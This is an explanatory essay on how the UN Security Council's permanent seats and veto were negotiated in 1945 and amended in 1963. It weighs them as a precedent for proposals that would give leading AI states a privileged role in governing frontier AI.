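# The Permanent Five of the UN Security Council as a Precedent for a Club of Frontier AI States

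## How the Security Council is built, and why AI proposals recall it

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and the main responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Five members are permanent (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of them can defeat a decision by voting against it. This power is known as the veto, though the word does not appear in the rules. The other ten members (the E10) have no veto and are elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. The arrangement dates from 1945, and no reform since then has taken the permanent seats or the veto away from the five or given either to a sixth state. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in it because very few states host the companies that build the most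 capable AI systems, and some plans for controlling those systems would give these states a say that others lack.

Six articles of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, contain nearly all the rules on how the Security Council is built.

### The power to bind

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. States normally take on international obligations one treaty at a time and can stay out of treaties they dislike. By joining the UN, however, a state agrees in advance to comply with Council decisions in which it may have had no part.

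In 1971, the International Court of Justice advised that UN member states must comply with the Security Council's decisions even if they voted against them or had no seat on the Council. The opinion, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*, concerned Namibia, which South Africa kept ruling after the UN had ended its right to do so. Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter place no such duty on states outside the UN, but almost every state is a member.

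Once the Security Council has found a threat to the peace (Article 39 of the UN Charter), it may order every member to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties with a country (Article 41). If that is not enough, it may use armed force (Article 42). The Charter generally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, but Article 2 makes an exception for these enforcement measures. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. The General Assembly can debate almost anything but can only make recommendations on questions of peace. The Council is therefore the only UN body that can make binding decisions on sanctions and force. Reuters (2026), in *Austria, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe elected UN Security Council*, called it the only UN body able to make legally binding decisions of any kind, which is slightly too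 strong, since the Assembly sets each member's budget contribution and the International Court of Justice's judgments bind the parties to a case.

### Two classes of member

Article 23 lists the permanent members by name and sets no criteria for gaining or keeping a permanent seat. It does give criteria for choosing the ten elected members: a state's contribution to peace and security, and a fair geographical spread. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly, and elected members cannot serve consecutive terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, African states hold three of the ten seats, the Asia-Pacific group two, Latin America and the Caribbean two, Western Europe and its associates two, and Eastern Europe one.

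The June 2026 election illustrates the difference in status between permanent and elected members. Germany lobbied hard for one of the two Western seats and lost, with 104 votes to Portugal's 134 and Austria's 131, according to Reuters. France and the United Kingdom, which belong to the same regional group, faced no ballot. Kyrgyzstan won a seat for the first time, leaving 59 states that have never served on the Council, according to *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council's 2027-28 Term* (PassBlue, 2026).

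The two classes are otherwise formally equal. Every member has one vote, and the presidency rotates monthly among the members.

### Counting the votes

Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes in favour. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which in practice has come to mean that no permanent member votes against it.

In an imaginary vote in October 2026, the Security Council considers a draft resolution that would oblige every state to report its largest AI data centres to UN inspectors. The elected members that year are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia (UN News, 2026). If all ten vote in favour, together with China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but Russia votes against, the draft fails despite a 14 to 1 vote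 in its favour. If Russia votes in favour and Denmark is the only member against, the resolution passes with the same count, and Denmark has to obey it.

Russia can instead abstain. As the United Nations explains in *Voting System*, a permanent member can do this when it dislikes a draft but does not want to block it. The fourteen votes in favour are then enough to pass the resolution, which binds Russia too.

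A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and a permanent member's vote against it counts as a veto only if it would otherwise have passed. A single veto can defeat a draft that all fourteen other members support. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure, describe a December 2014 draft that called for an end to the Israeli occupation. The United States voted against it, but only eight members voted in favour, so the draft would have failed anyway and the American vote was not a veto. A permanent member can therefore avoid casting a veto by persuading enough others to abstain. Five months later, a resolution on small arms passed with the minimum nine votes while China, Russia and four elected members abstained, as Sievers and Daws (2015) record in *Resolution passed by minimum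 number of affirmative votes*.

| Vote | For | Against | Not voting for or against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: Russia alone against | 14 | 1 | 0 | Fails (veto) |
| Imagined: Denmark alone against | 14 | 1 | 0 | Passes |
| Imagined: Russia abstains | 14 | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| Palestine draft, 2014: United States and Australia against | 8 | 2 | 5 | Fails, one vote short |
| Small arms, 2015: China and Russia abstain | 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes |
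| Middle East conference, 1973: no permanent member in favour | 10 | 0 | 5 | Passes |

The last row seems to conflict with the phrase "concurring votes of the permanent members", which, read literally, requires all five to vote yes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces how the Council abandoned the literal reading. At the founding conference in 1945, the future permanent members gave the impression that all five would have to vote yes, though in private they had not settled what an abstention would do. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate said that his voting against a draft on Spain would block it, and abstained instead; the Council treated the draft as adopted. In August 1947 Britain abstained on Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat its abstention as a veto. The Syrian president of the Council replied that this was already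 how the Council treated abstentions, and no member objected.

South Africa tried to reopen the matter in the Namibia case. It objected that two permanent members had abstained when the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. The Court answered that the Council had long and consistently interpreted voluntary abstentions as not blocking a resolution. In 1973, the ten elected members passed a resolution on a Middle East conference while four permanent members abstained and China took no part. Until 1965, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, so its six elected members could not have done this alone.

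So the voting rule loosened without an amendment, but the change suited the permanent members. It let each of them express disapproval without blocking a resolution, and it took nothing away from them.

The Charter limits the veto in two ways. First, the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which pass with any nine votes (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Working Methods*). The Charter's articles under the heading "Procedure" cover matters such as where the Council meets and which outside states it invites to speak. Members disagreed in the early years about what else was procedural, and in 1949 the General Assembly sent the Council a list of questions that it thought should count. Second, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. That duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force,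 so a permanent member that attacks its neighbour may vote on whether the Council should act against it under that chapter.

The veto also covers more than war and peace. The General Assembly can admit a new member or appoint a Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can block that recommendation. In 1972 China used its veto to keep Bangladesh out of the UN.

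### The lock on the rules

Changing these rules requires an amendment under Article 108. Two-thirds of all the Assembly's members, present or not, must vote for it, which is now 129 of 193. Two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, must then ratify it, or formally accept it under their own constitutions. The permanent members have no veto in the Assembly, so it could adopt an amendment against the wishes of all five. But the amendment cannot take effect if any one of them refuses to ratify it, even if the other 192 states have done so.

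A permanent member can block an amendment under Article 108 by not ratifying it, without casting a vote or giving a reason, whereas abstaining in the Council does not block a resolution. The obstacle may be a legislature rather than a government. In the United States, a treaty needs the Senate's approval, as Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN's Treaty Section, pointed out in an interview for IPS's *UN Charter*. The US Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could hold up a change that every other country had accepted.

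Each permanent member can block changes proposed under Article 109, which allows for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Calling the conference takes two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council, and the permanent members have no veto over that decision. But the conference's recommendations take effect only when two-thirds of UN members have ratified them, "including all the permanent members".

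The same rule applies to an amendment that would abolish the veto or remove one of the five from Article 23, so the state losing its privilege would have to ratify the loss. The other members could not expel that state either, because under Articles 5 and 6 the General Assembly may suspend or expel a state only on the Council's recommendation, which the state could veto. A mistaken or outdated choice of permanent members therefore cannot be corrected without the consent of the states that gained from it. The Charter has been amended, including to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, but no amendment has changed the privilege of the five. Security Council Report, in *Living with the Veto* (2026), concludes that the veto in its present form is "likely here to stay for the foreseeable future" and focuses on ways to restrain its use.

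### Two grounds of legitimacy

An institution can have legal power without legitimacy, which here means the belief among states or publics that it has the right to decide, whether or not they like the decision. That belief can rest on fair procedure, in which those who must obey have a proper part in deciding, or on useful results. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy. The Charter draws on both. Article 2 founds the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members, while in Article 24 the members give responsibility to a few of their number to ensure "prompt and effective action". A permanent seat with a veto is very hard to defend as fair procedure, so its defenders have to argue from results, chiefly that the great powers would not have joined a UN without it. That defence is much weaker when the results are poor. According to Security Council Report, complaints that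 the veto is unfair and undemocratic have grown sharper because other states think its holders are failing to keep the peace. Reform can also bring the two grounds into conflict. Giving the veto to five more states might make the Council more representative, but it would double the number of governments able to block action.

### Why people now draw the comparison

A frontier AI state is a state whose territory hosts developers able to train the most capable AI models. Hosting data centres that foreign companies use is not enough. The list of such states is very short at present, though it can change with each new generation of models. The Indian Express, in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, describes the United States and China as the two leading powers in AI development. Both are permanent members of the Council. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI would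 be worth little without them, and the great powers were in a similar position when they made the veto a condition of founding the UN. Some proposals, like the UN's founders, give the leading powers a special role. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on AI training that all parties accept, overseen by an executive council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an American-led partnership of allies to carry out the largest training runs. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) instead treats the Council as a warning, because states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies from enforcement.

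The subject reached the Council itself on 23 September 2026, at a meeting that France convened. The heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for safeguards and for some assurance that power over AI would not end up with one company or one country (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a licensing system for frontier models (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, called the United States the leader at the frontier, said that each country should legislate for its own people, and rejected "new global governance structures" (A News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026).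 The United States, which as the strongest state in 1945 had insisted on a privileged seat in the new institution, was now arguing against creating one for AI.

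## San Francisco, 1945: how smaller states came to accept the veto

The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920, also had a Council with permanent seats for the leading powers, but those powers had no special voting right. Except on procedure and in a few cases where the parties to a dispute had to stand aside, both the Council and the Assembly could act only if every state at the meeting agreed. The lawyer Robert James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly.

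Those vetoes did not keep the great powers in the League. The United States never joined, because too many senators disliked Article 10 of the Covenant, which committed members to protect one another's territory. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, voted against a Council resolution on the invasion and later left. Germany left in 1933. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and according to James, Stalin recalled the expulsion when he insisted on a broad veto in the United Nations.

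The Allied planners concluded that the League had had too many vetoes and too few great powers. *Enhancing Diversity and Representation Within the United Nations Security Council* describes their design as a firm departure from the League, where states had essentially equal status in decisions. Most countries would lose the veto they had held in the League and become bound by the Council's decisions, while the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

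### What the great powers settled in advance

In October 1943 the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China promised an organization based on the "sovereign equality" of all peace-loving states. Two months later Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, sent President Roosevelt a plan in which a decision on the use of force would need either three-quarters of the council's votes or the agreement of all four powers. American drafts therefore included the idea of a veto early on. James shows that the leaders of all four powers wanted one, contrary to a popular account in which Stalin forced it on reluctant democracies. They disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese opposed this, but the Soviet Union considered it necessary because it expected to have no friends on the Council.

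The talks at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944 did not settle that disagreement. They ran in two rounds because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not meet with China, which was. The diplomats agreed on most of a draft charter, including an eleven-member council with six elected seats. They left out the voting rule and published a note that it was "still under consideration", according to the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*.

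American leaders then began to see the merits of the Soviet position. In January 1945 Roosevelt said he was worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote. At Yalta the next month, he, Churchill and Stalin compromised on the rule now in the Charter. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but can still veto sanctions and the use of force. The journalist James Reston, quoted by James, noted that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition".

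James judges that three vetoes would have been enough to found the UN. France and China got the other two because Britain and the United States backed them. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and as a second colonial empire beside its own. *Enhancing Diversity and Representation Within the United Nations Security Council* instead stresses the fear that Germany or Japan might recover. Stalin would have preferred only two vetoes, one for himself and one for the Americans. Roosevelt also considered Brazil for a while, and nobody used a test of power to choose France and China over it.

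France nearly stayed out of the Permanent Five. The Dumbarton Oaks draft promised it a permanent seat only "in due course". France declined to sponsor the San Francisco conference, signalled that it might not take the seat, and tabled amendments to narrow the veto. For a few months it seemed the one sizeable power that might lead the smaller states against the veto. Then the Americans courted it, and French officials began to think about their colonies. One official cabled Paris that a veto could stop the Council from "meddling unduly" in French affairs. Midway through the conference, French troops entered Syria and Lebanon without either government's consent. Stephen Schlesinger, a historian of the conference whom James quotes, thinks the campaign against the veto gradually collapsed because France decided to take the seat.

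### The questionnaire

The conference opened on 25 April 1945, and fifty nations eventually attended. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting, so smaller states could in principle outvote the great powers. But the delegates worked from the great powers' draft, and Time reported during the conference that the Yalta agreement on the veto "was considered inviolate".

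H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. The Allies had left Australia out of their postwar planning, and Moreen Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, thinks resentment at this spurred the Australians on. Evatt accepted that the great powers might need a veto over sanctions and force, since they would do most of the fighting, but he objected to what he called "a veto on a talking match".

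Suppose Chile and Peru have a border dispute and both ask the Council to propose terms. Ten of the eleven members agree, but France, which has no part in the dispute, votes against, so the proposal fails under the Yalta formula. Evatt could find no satisfactory argument for that result. He also attacked the rule that every permanent member must ratify any amendment, which gave the great powers "a right of veto in perpetuity". Australia proposed that an amendment should take effect if two-thirds of the Assembly approved it twice, with three of the permanent members in favour (Department of External Affairs, 1945).

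When the committee on the Council's structure took up the veto on 17 May, most speakers supported Australia's view. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, lists fourteen delegations that supported it strongly, among them Canada, Brazil, Belgium, Egypt and Argentina. The four sponsoring governments opposed it with the support of five others. Two of the five were Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics for which Stalin had sought separate membership at Yalta. South Africa and France said they would accept the Yalta formula to keep the great powers united, and South Africa added that it was not doing so on the merits.

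New Zealand had meanwhile asked the sponsors which decisions the veto covered. The British delegate thought a permanent member could not block an inquiry into a dispute, but Evatt, a former judge, thought that on a strict reading it could. On 22 May a subcommittee therefore sent the sponsors a list of questions, fifteen of them drafted by the Australians. The cable gives the number of questions as 22, while later writers give it as 23. Question 19 was who would decide whether a matter was procedural and so exempt from the veto.

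The great powers could not agree on the answer. Their deputies had a draft ready by 26 May, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945). But on 1 June the Soviet delegation told the others that, in Moscow's view, a permanent member could stop the Council from even discussing a dispute. US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius replied that the United States could not sign a charter that allowed this.

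A second cable titled *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) shows how close the conference came to failing. Forde and Evatt reported that Lord Halifax, the senior British delegate, saw three options: stop the conference; write free discussion into the text, which would pass but might drive the Soviet Union out; or approve a charter that would not take effect until the great powers had settled the question. Halifax preferred the third. The conference never had to choose, because on 6 June an American envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow. Stalin called it "an insignificant matter" and immediately overruled his foreign minister.

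### The statement of 7 June

The four sponsors issued their reply the next day, and France endorsed it. The United Nations reprints the text in its official repertory of practice on Article 27. The reply did not answer the questions one by one. The sponsors conceded that no single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute, but argued that anything the Council did beyond that might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. They held that the chain began when the Council ordered an investigation or called on the parties to settle, so the veto had to apply from that point.

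This is not a strong argument. A permanent member that let an investigation go ahead could still veto sanctions. The sponsors could answer that blocking the last step is politically harder after agreeing to the earlier ones. That is true, and it explains why a great power would want the veto, but it gives other states no reason to grant it.

The sponsors also made two better arguments. The first was that the new system reduced the number of states that could block a decision alone, since any Council member could do so under the League's rule. The second was that any five of the six elected members could also block a decision by acting together, because it needed seven votes out of eleven. The sponsors added that it was unreasonable to make the states with the heaviest responsibility for keeping the peace act on decisions they had not agreed to.

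In answer to Question 19, the sponsoring powers said that the Charter would usually make clear which matters were procedural. If there was doubt, the Council would vote on it, and the veto would apply to that vote. A permanent member could therefore use one veto to have a matter treated as substantive and a second to block it, which became known as the double veto. James suggests that he might have advised the smaller states not to ask the question without knowing the answer.

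### The two votes

Australia then put its amendment to the committee, which would have removed the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Senator Tom Connally of Texas, a member of the American delegation, told the delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" As he said it, he tore up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table.

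The amendment failed on the night of 12 to 13 June. Minutes later, Evatt cabled the result to Chifley (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945): ten for, twenty against, fifteen abstaining and five absent. The states that voted with Australia included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for the Australian position. Evatt called the vote "remarkable evidence of general approval", although twice as many states had voted against the amendment as for it.

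He had a point about the abstentions, though. The committee approved the voting article itself by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 states abstaining. The article needed a two-thirds majority, so it would have failed if all 15 had voted against it.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Needed to pass | If every abstainer had sided with the veto's critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
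| Australian amendment | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 of 30 | 25 of 45, with 30 needed: still fails |
| Voting article | 30 | 2 | 15 | 22 of 32 | 30 of 47, with 32 needed: fails |

The fifteen abstaining states could not have carried the amendment even if they and the five absent delegations had all voted for it. But they could have defeated the great powers' voting article if at least fourteen of them had voted against it. Every delegate had just watched Connally demonstrate what defeating it would mean.

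### What the smaller states received

The Dumbarton Oaks draft already included the six elected seats, so smaller states did not win them at San Francisco. On 5 May the sponsors added the Charter's two criteria for filling those seats. The criterion about contributions gave middle-sized states such as Canada some claim to be chosen, but no guarantee.

The right of self-defence in Article 51 was more valuable. The Dumbarton Oaks draft forbade regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Council's authorization, which any permanent member could veto. Latin American states had agreed in Mexico City that March to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, and they feared that a veto could prevent them from helping each other. The Americans, who had their own reasons for wanting a free hand in the hemisphere, helped to draft Article 51. It preserves the "inherent right" of individual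 or collective self-defence against an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Other states can therefore lawfully defend a state under attack even if a veto stops the Council from doing so. NATO and the Warsaw Pact later used this article as their legal basis.

The smaller states also obtained the promise of a later review of the Charter. Many of them wanted a conference to review the whole document after a fixed period. Minutes published by the US State Department show that the American delegation had no strong objection to a fixed date and was willing to let two-thirds of the members, rather than three-quarters, call the conference. Its main worry was that the other delegations had found this out, which weakened its bargaining position.

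The result was the third paragraph of Article 109. If no review conference had taken place before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then approve it. This guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, although Democracy Without Borders' *United Nations charter reform and the unfulfilled promise of San Francisco*, by the reform advocate Shahr-yar Sharei, describes it as a provision that the conference should be held by 1955. The Americans had given away very little, since any of the five could still refuse to ratify the results.

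The General Assembly voted on schedule in November 1955. It decided that a review conference should be held "at an appropriate time", and set up a committee of all the members to choose the date. The Security Council concurred in December; the Soviet Union voted against, but its vote did not count as a veto. With the Cold War under way, hardly any government expected a conference to achieve much. The committee reported for more than a decade without settling on a date, and no review conference has been held.

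The Article 109 Coalition, a group of campaigning organizations, is now pressing governments to call a Charter review conference, and its supporters have to decide which voting rule to rely on. Sharei holds that Article 109's third paragraph is still in force, so the votes of 97 of the 193 members would be enough in the Assembly. According to the UN's own note to the Charter, the Assembly and the Council already acted on that paragraph in 1955, which would mean the campaign needs the ordinary two-thirds, or 129 votes. The second reading seems more natural, since the paragraph refers to a single session.

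Sharei's more interesting argument is that a permanent member would find it hard to block an amendment at the ratification stage. The Charter sets no deadline for ratification, so a member that disliked the amendment would have to hold out for years against most of the world, and he observes that the five have tended to yield at that point. But the amendments they have ratified so far did not affect their own seats or vetoes, so this record is weak evidence of how they would treat one that did.

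### Consent or ultimatum

In *After Anarchy* (2007), the political scientist Ian Hurd argues that the long debate at San Francisco helped legitimize the Security Council even though it left the veto in place, because states are more likely to accept an unequal institution as rightful when they have had a real hearing. The opposing view is that the smaller states faced an ultimatum and the debate was for show. Peter Gowan comes close to this view in New Left Review when he credits Schlesinger with showing that the UN was thoroughly American in conception and construction.

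The debate was probably not just for show, because the great powers stayed for two months when they could have signed a treaty among themselves. Connally remarked that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". The smaller states' questions also changed the outcome on free discussion, where the disagreement might otherwise have come to light only after everyone had ratified. Forde and Evatt doubted that a charter allowing a veto on discussion would get enough ratifications to come into force, so the smaller states had some power as a group. Still, the Soviet Union gave way because the United States refused to sign, not because Evatt had persuaded it.

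The evidence for an ultimatum is much stronger on the veto itself. The Yalta formula went into the Charter without substantive change. Canada and Belgium argued for the Australian position in May but abstained on it in June, and the "chain of events" argument is unlikely to have won them over in between. South Africa said openly that it was voting for great-power unity and not for the formula. Charles Malik, a Lebanese delegate, wrote in his diary of "intrigue, lobbying, secret arrangements" and said that the bargaining nauseated him. Each of these states was choosing between a UN with this veto and no UN, a few weeks after the war in Europe had ended.

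That choice was free in the sense that a state could refuse, though none did. The delegates of all fifty governments, including Colombia and Cuba, approved the Charter, according to the US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*. But their unanimity cannot settle the question about Hurd's thesis, because states could have signed for different reasons. Wendy Wong, reviewing his book in *After Anarchy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2008), objects that he does not establish why the small states supported the UN. They may have found the Allies' idea legitimate, or they may simply have wanted some international body after such a war.

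The dissenters' next moves fit Wong's second explanation better. In 1946 Cuba asked the General Assembly to call a review conference to eliminate the veto, and Australia brought a complaint about how the permanent members were using it. The United States preferred to learn from experience whether the Charter needed changing. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* reports that Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, declared himself categorically opposed to any amendment. The Assembly settled for asking the five permanent members not to let the veto get in the way of prompt decisions.

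## 1963, 1971 and 1991: the changes that went through

In 1945 the veto's critics were a minority in a small organization. By the early 1960s decolonization had increased the UN's membership from 51 states to over 110, and most of the new members were in Africa and Asia. They sought more elected seats rather than changes to the veto, and in 1963 they won the only enlargement the Security Council has had. China's permanent seat also changed holders in 1971, as did the Soviet Union's in 1991, both without a Charter amendment.

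### The enlargement of 1963

An informal understanding of 1946 divided the six elected seats among the regions. By 1965, according to a message from President Lyndon Johnson printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), Latin America had two seats, Africa and Asia had two between them, Western Europe had one, and Asia and Eastern Europe shared the last. African and Asian states had grown from 13 of the UN's 51 members in 1945 to 61 of 114.

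That gave the African and Asian states just over half the votes in the General Assembly, but an amendment needs two-thirds, so they needed Latin America's support. Latin American governments had proposed a Council of thirteen. On 16 December 1963, the last day of the committee handling the matter, the two groups struck a bargain during a break in the meeting. According to the summary record, the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting*, India read out the new terms: fifteen members, ten of them elected, and nine votes to pass a resolution instead of seven. The African and Asian states promised that Latin America would keep its existing share of the seats for another year if ratification was slow.

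The Assembly adopted the plan the next day as resolution 1991 A (XVIII), by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The resolution set the regional shares that still apply, giving Africa and Asia half of the elected seats, and called on members to ratify the Charter amendments by 1 September 1965 (UN General Assembly, 1963). The amended Charter does not include the regional shares, so the Assembly could change them without the permanent members' consent.

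The new numbers let the developing countries block decisions as well as be heard. Seven members can now stop any resolution by withholding their votes, because that leaves at most eight of the nine votes needed. Africa, Asia and Latin America together hold exactly seven elected seats. Under the old rule five members could block a resolution, and those regions held four or five seats, depending on whose turn it was in the split seat.

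China was the only permanent member to vote for the change. Its seat still belonged to the government of the Republic of China, which had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and ruled from Taipei. The votes below come from the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), and the ratification dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1966).

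| Permanent member | Vote, 17 December 1963 | Reason it gave | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (Taipei) | For | Africa and Asia deserved more weight | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | Wanted to wait for a decision acceptable to all | 24 August 1965 |
| Soviet Union | Against | No amendment was lawful without Beijing | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | Needed time to study the larger figure | 4 June 1965 |
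| United States | Abstained | Wanted its hands free while it studied the plan | 31 August 1965 |

Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet delegate, said his government wanted more African and Asian seats, but objected that every permanent member had to ratify an amendment and the real China was not there to do so. He added that Beijing's deputy foreign minister had told the Soviet ambassador that China would rather redistribute the existing seats. Albania, which had sided with Beijing in its quarrel with Moscow, then read out a Chinese news agency report accusing Fedorenko of distorting China's position. Indonesia quoted a September letter from Beijing to Asian and African governments, which said that enlargement and China's own seat "should not and need not be bundled together". After the vote, Fedorenko said that no permanent member had supported the resolution, not counting Taipei, which held China's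 seat.

### Why those that held back ratified

Britain and the United States abstained, but both delegations told the committee that they favoured a larger Council and that their abstention did not bind their governments. The Americans had been ready to vote for a Council of thirteen members. In March 1965 a British minister told Parliament that the government had announced it would ratify the amendments and was taking the necessary steps (Hansard, 1965). The amendments kept the veto and the five permanent seats, and in his April message to the Senate Johnson argued that they were realistic and fair to the new members and that they "fully protect the basic interests of the permanent members".

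France had voted against the change and had to reverse its position to ratify it. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, Moutet (1965), the senator who reported on the ratification bill, called that vote a mistake because other countries had taken it for a relic of colonial attitudes. He too noted that the rights of the five remained intact. The foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, gave a less embarrassing explanation, that the dispute had been over numbers and that France and the Soviet Union had held out for thirteen members until Britain and the United States switched to fifteen at the last moment. This does not fit the record very well, since Britain and the United States abstained and the Soviet Union's stated objection was about China. His reason for ratifying was that, given how the Assembly had voted, France had no grounds to refuse.

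Another French motive appears in the same report. France and the Soviet Union were then refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations that they thought the Assembly had no power to authorize. Ribière, who had reported on the bill to the lower house, hoped that the reform would restore some of the Council's standing and make it a counterweight to an overgrown Assembly. France had a veto in the Council but only one of 114 votes in the Assembly, so it had good reason to want the Council to be respected.

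That reasoning may also explain why the Soviet Union, which had objected most firmly, ratified before any other permanent member. Rivalry with China is another likely cause. Both governments were competing for friends in Africa and Asia, and once Beijing had denied standing in the way of enlargement, Moscow could no longer cite loyalty to Beijing as its reason for opposing it. Both explanations are only inferences. The Soviet Union also kept its legal position, protesting in October 1965 that Taipei's ratification was illegal. If that was right, one of the five required ratifications was missing and the amendment had never taken effect. The Soviet Union nevertheless took part in the enlarged Council, whose new members began their terms on 1 January 1966.

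The United States was the last of the five to deposit its ratification, on 31 August, one day before the deadline. By then 95 states had ratified the amendment, more than the 76 required, and it came into force the same day.

The new states could not compel any of this, but they could make it embarrassing to be the only government that refused. Once they had Latin America's votes, they could adopt the amendment over the great powers' objections and publicly ask each of the five to ratify it by a set date. With ratification in mind, Algeria's delegate asked governments that could not support the text to abstain, because a vote against would be harder for them and their parliaments to reverse later. Egypt's delegate suggested that Moscow let the resolution through and see whether the China question changed before ratification fell due. When the Soviet Union and France asked for a postponement,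 Ethiopia's delegate replied that his side had spent over six weeks negotiating and wanted to see how everybody voted.

It also helped that the five had little to lose by agreeing. Together, they had needed the votes of two elected members to pass a resolution and would now need four, but none of them would lose any power it could use alone. The Charter's later amendments have been similar. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists only two more, one to Article 61, on the Economic and Social Council, and one to Article 109, on review conferences.

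### How much voting power moved

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this in 1954. Suppose the members of the Council come forward one at a time, in random order, to support a resolution. The member whose support first allows the resolution to pass is called pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

As an elected member of the enlarged Council, Ghana, for example, would be pivotal only if it were the ninth member to join the coalition in favour of a resolution and all five permanent members were among the first eight. If one of the five had not yet joined, the resolution could not pass until it did, and that permanent member would be pivotal instead.

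The chance that Ghana comes ninth out of fifteen is 1/15. There are 3,003 ways to choose the eight members ahead of it from the other fourteen. Of these groups, 84 include all five permanent members, with the three remaining places filled from the other nine elected members. Ghana's index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.86%, and the five permanent members have the rest.

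On the old eleven-member Council, an elected member could cast the deciding vote only if it came seventh in the voting order, after all five permanent members and one of the other five elected members. There are 210 possible groups of six members that could vote before it, and 5 of them include all five permanent members.

| | Seven votes of eleven | Nine votes of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming in the deciding place | 1/11 | 1/15 |
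| Chance that all five permanent members are already there | 5/210 | 84/3,003 |
| Index of one elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Index of all elected members | 1.30% | 1.86% |
| Index of one permanent member | 19.74% | 19.63% |
| Index of the permanent five | 98.70% | 98.14% |

After six weeks of negotiation and twenty months of ratification, the five permanent members had given up about half a percentage point of voting power. Each elected member became slightly weaker because there were more of them.

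The gain looks even smaller given the growth in UN membership. In 1945, 46 states without a permanent seat shared 1.30% of the power, or 0.028% each if all had the same chance of being elected. In 1965, 109 such states shared 1.86%, or 0.017% each. Without the enlargement, each would have had 0.012%. The reform therefore restored about a third of what the average state without a permanent seat had lost as the membership grew.

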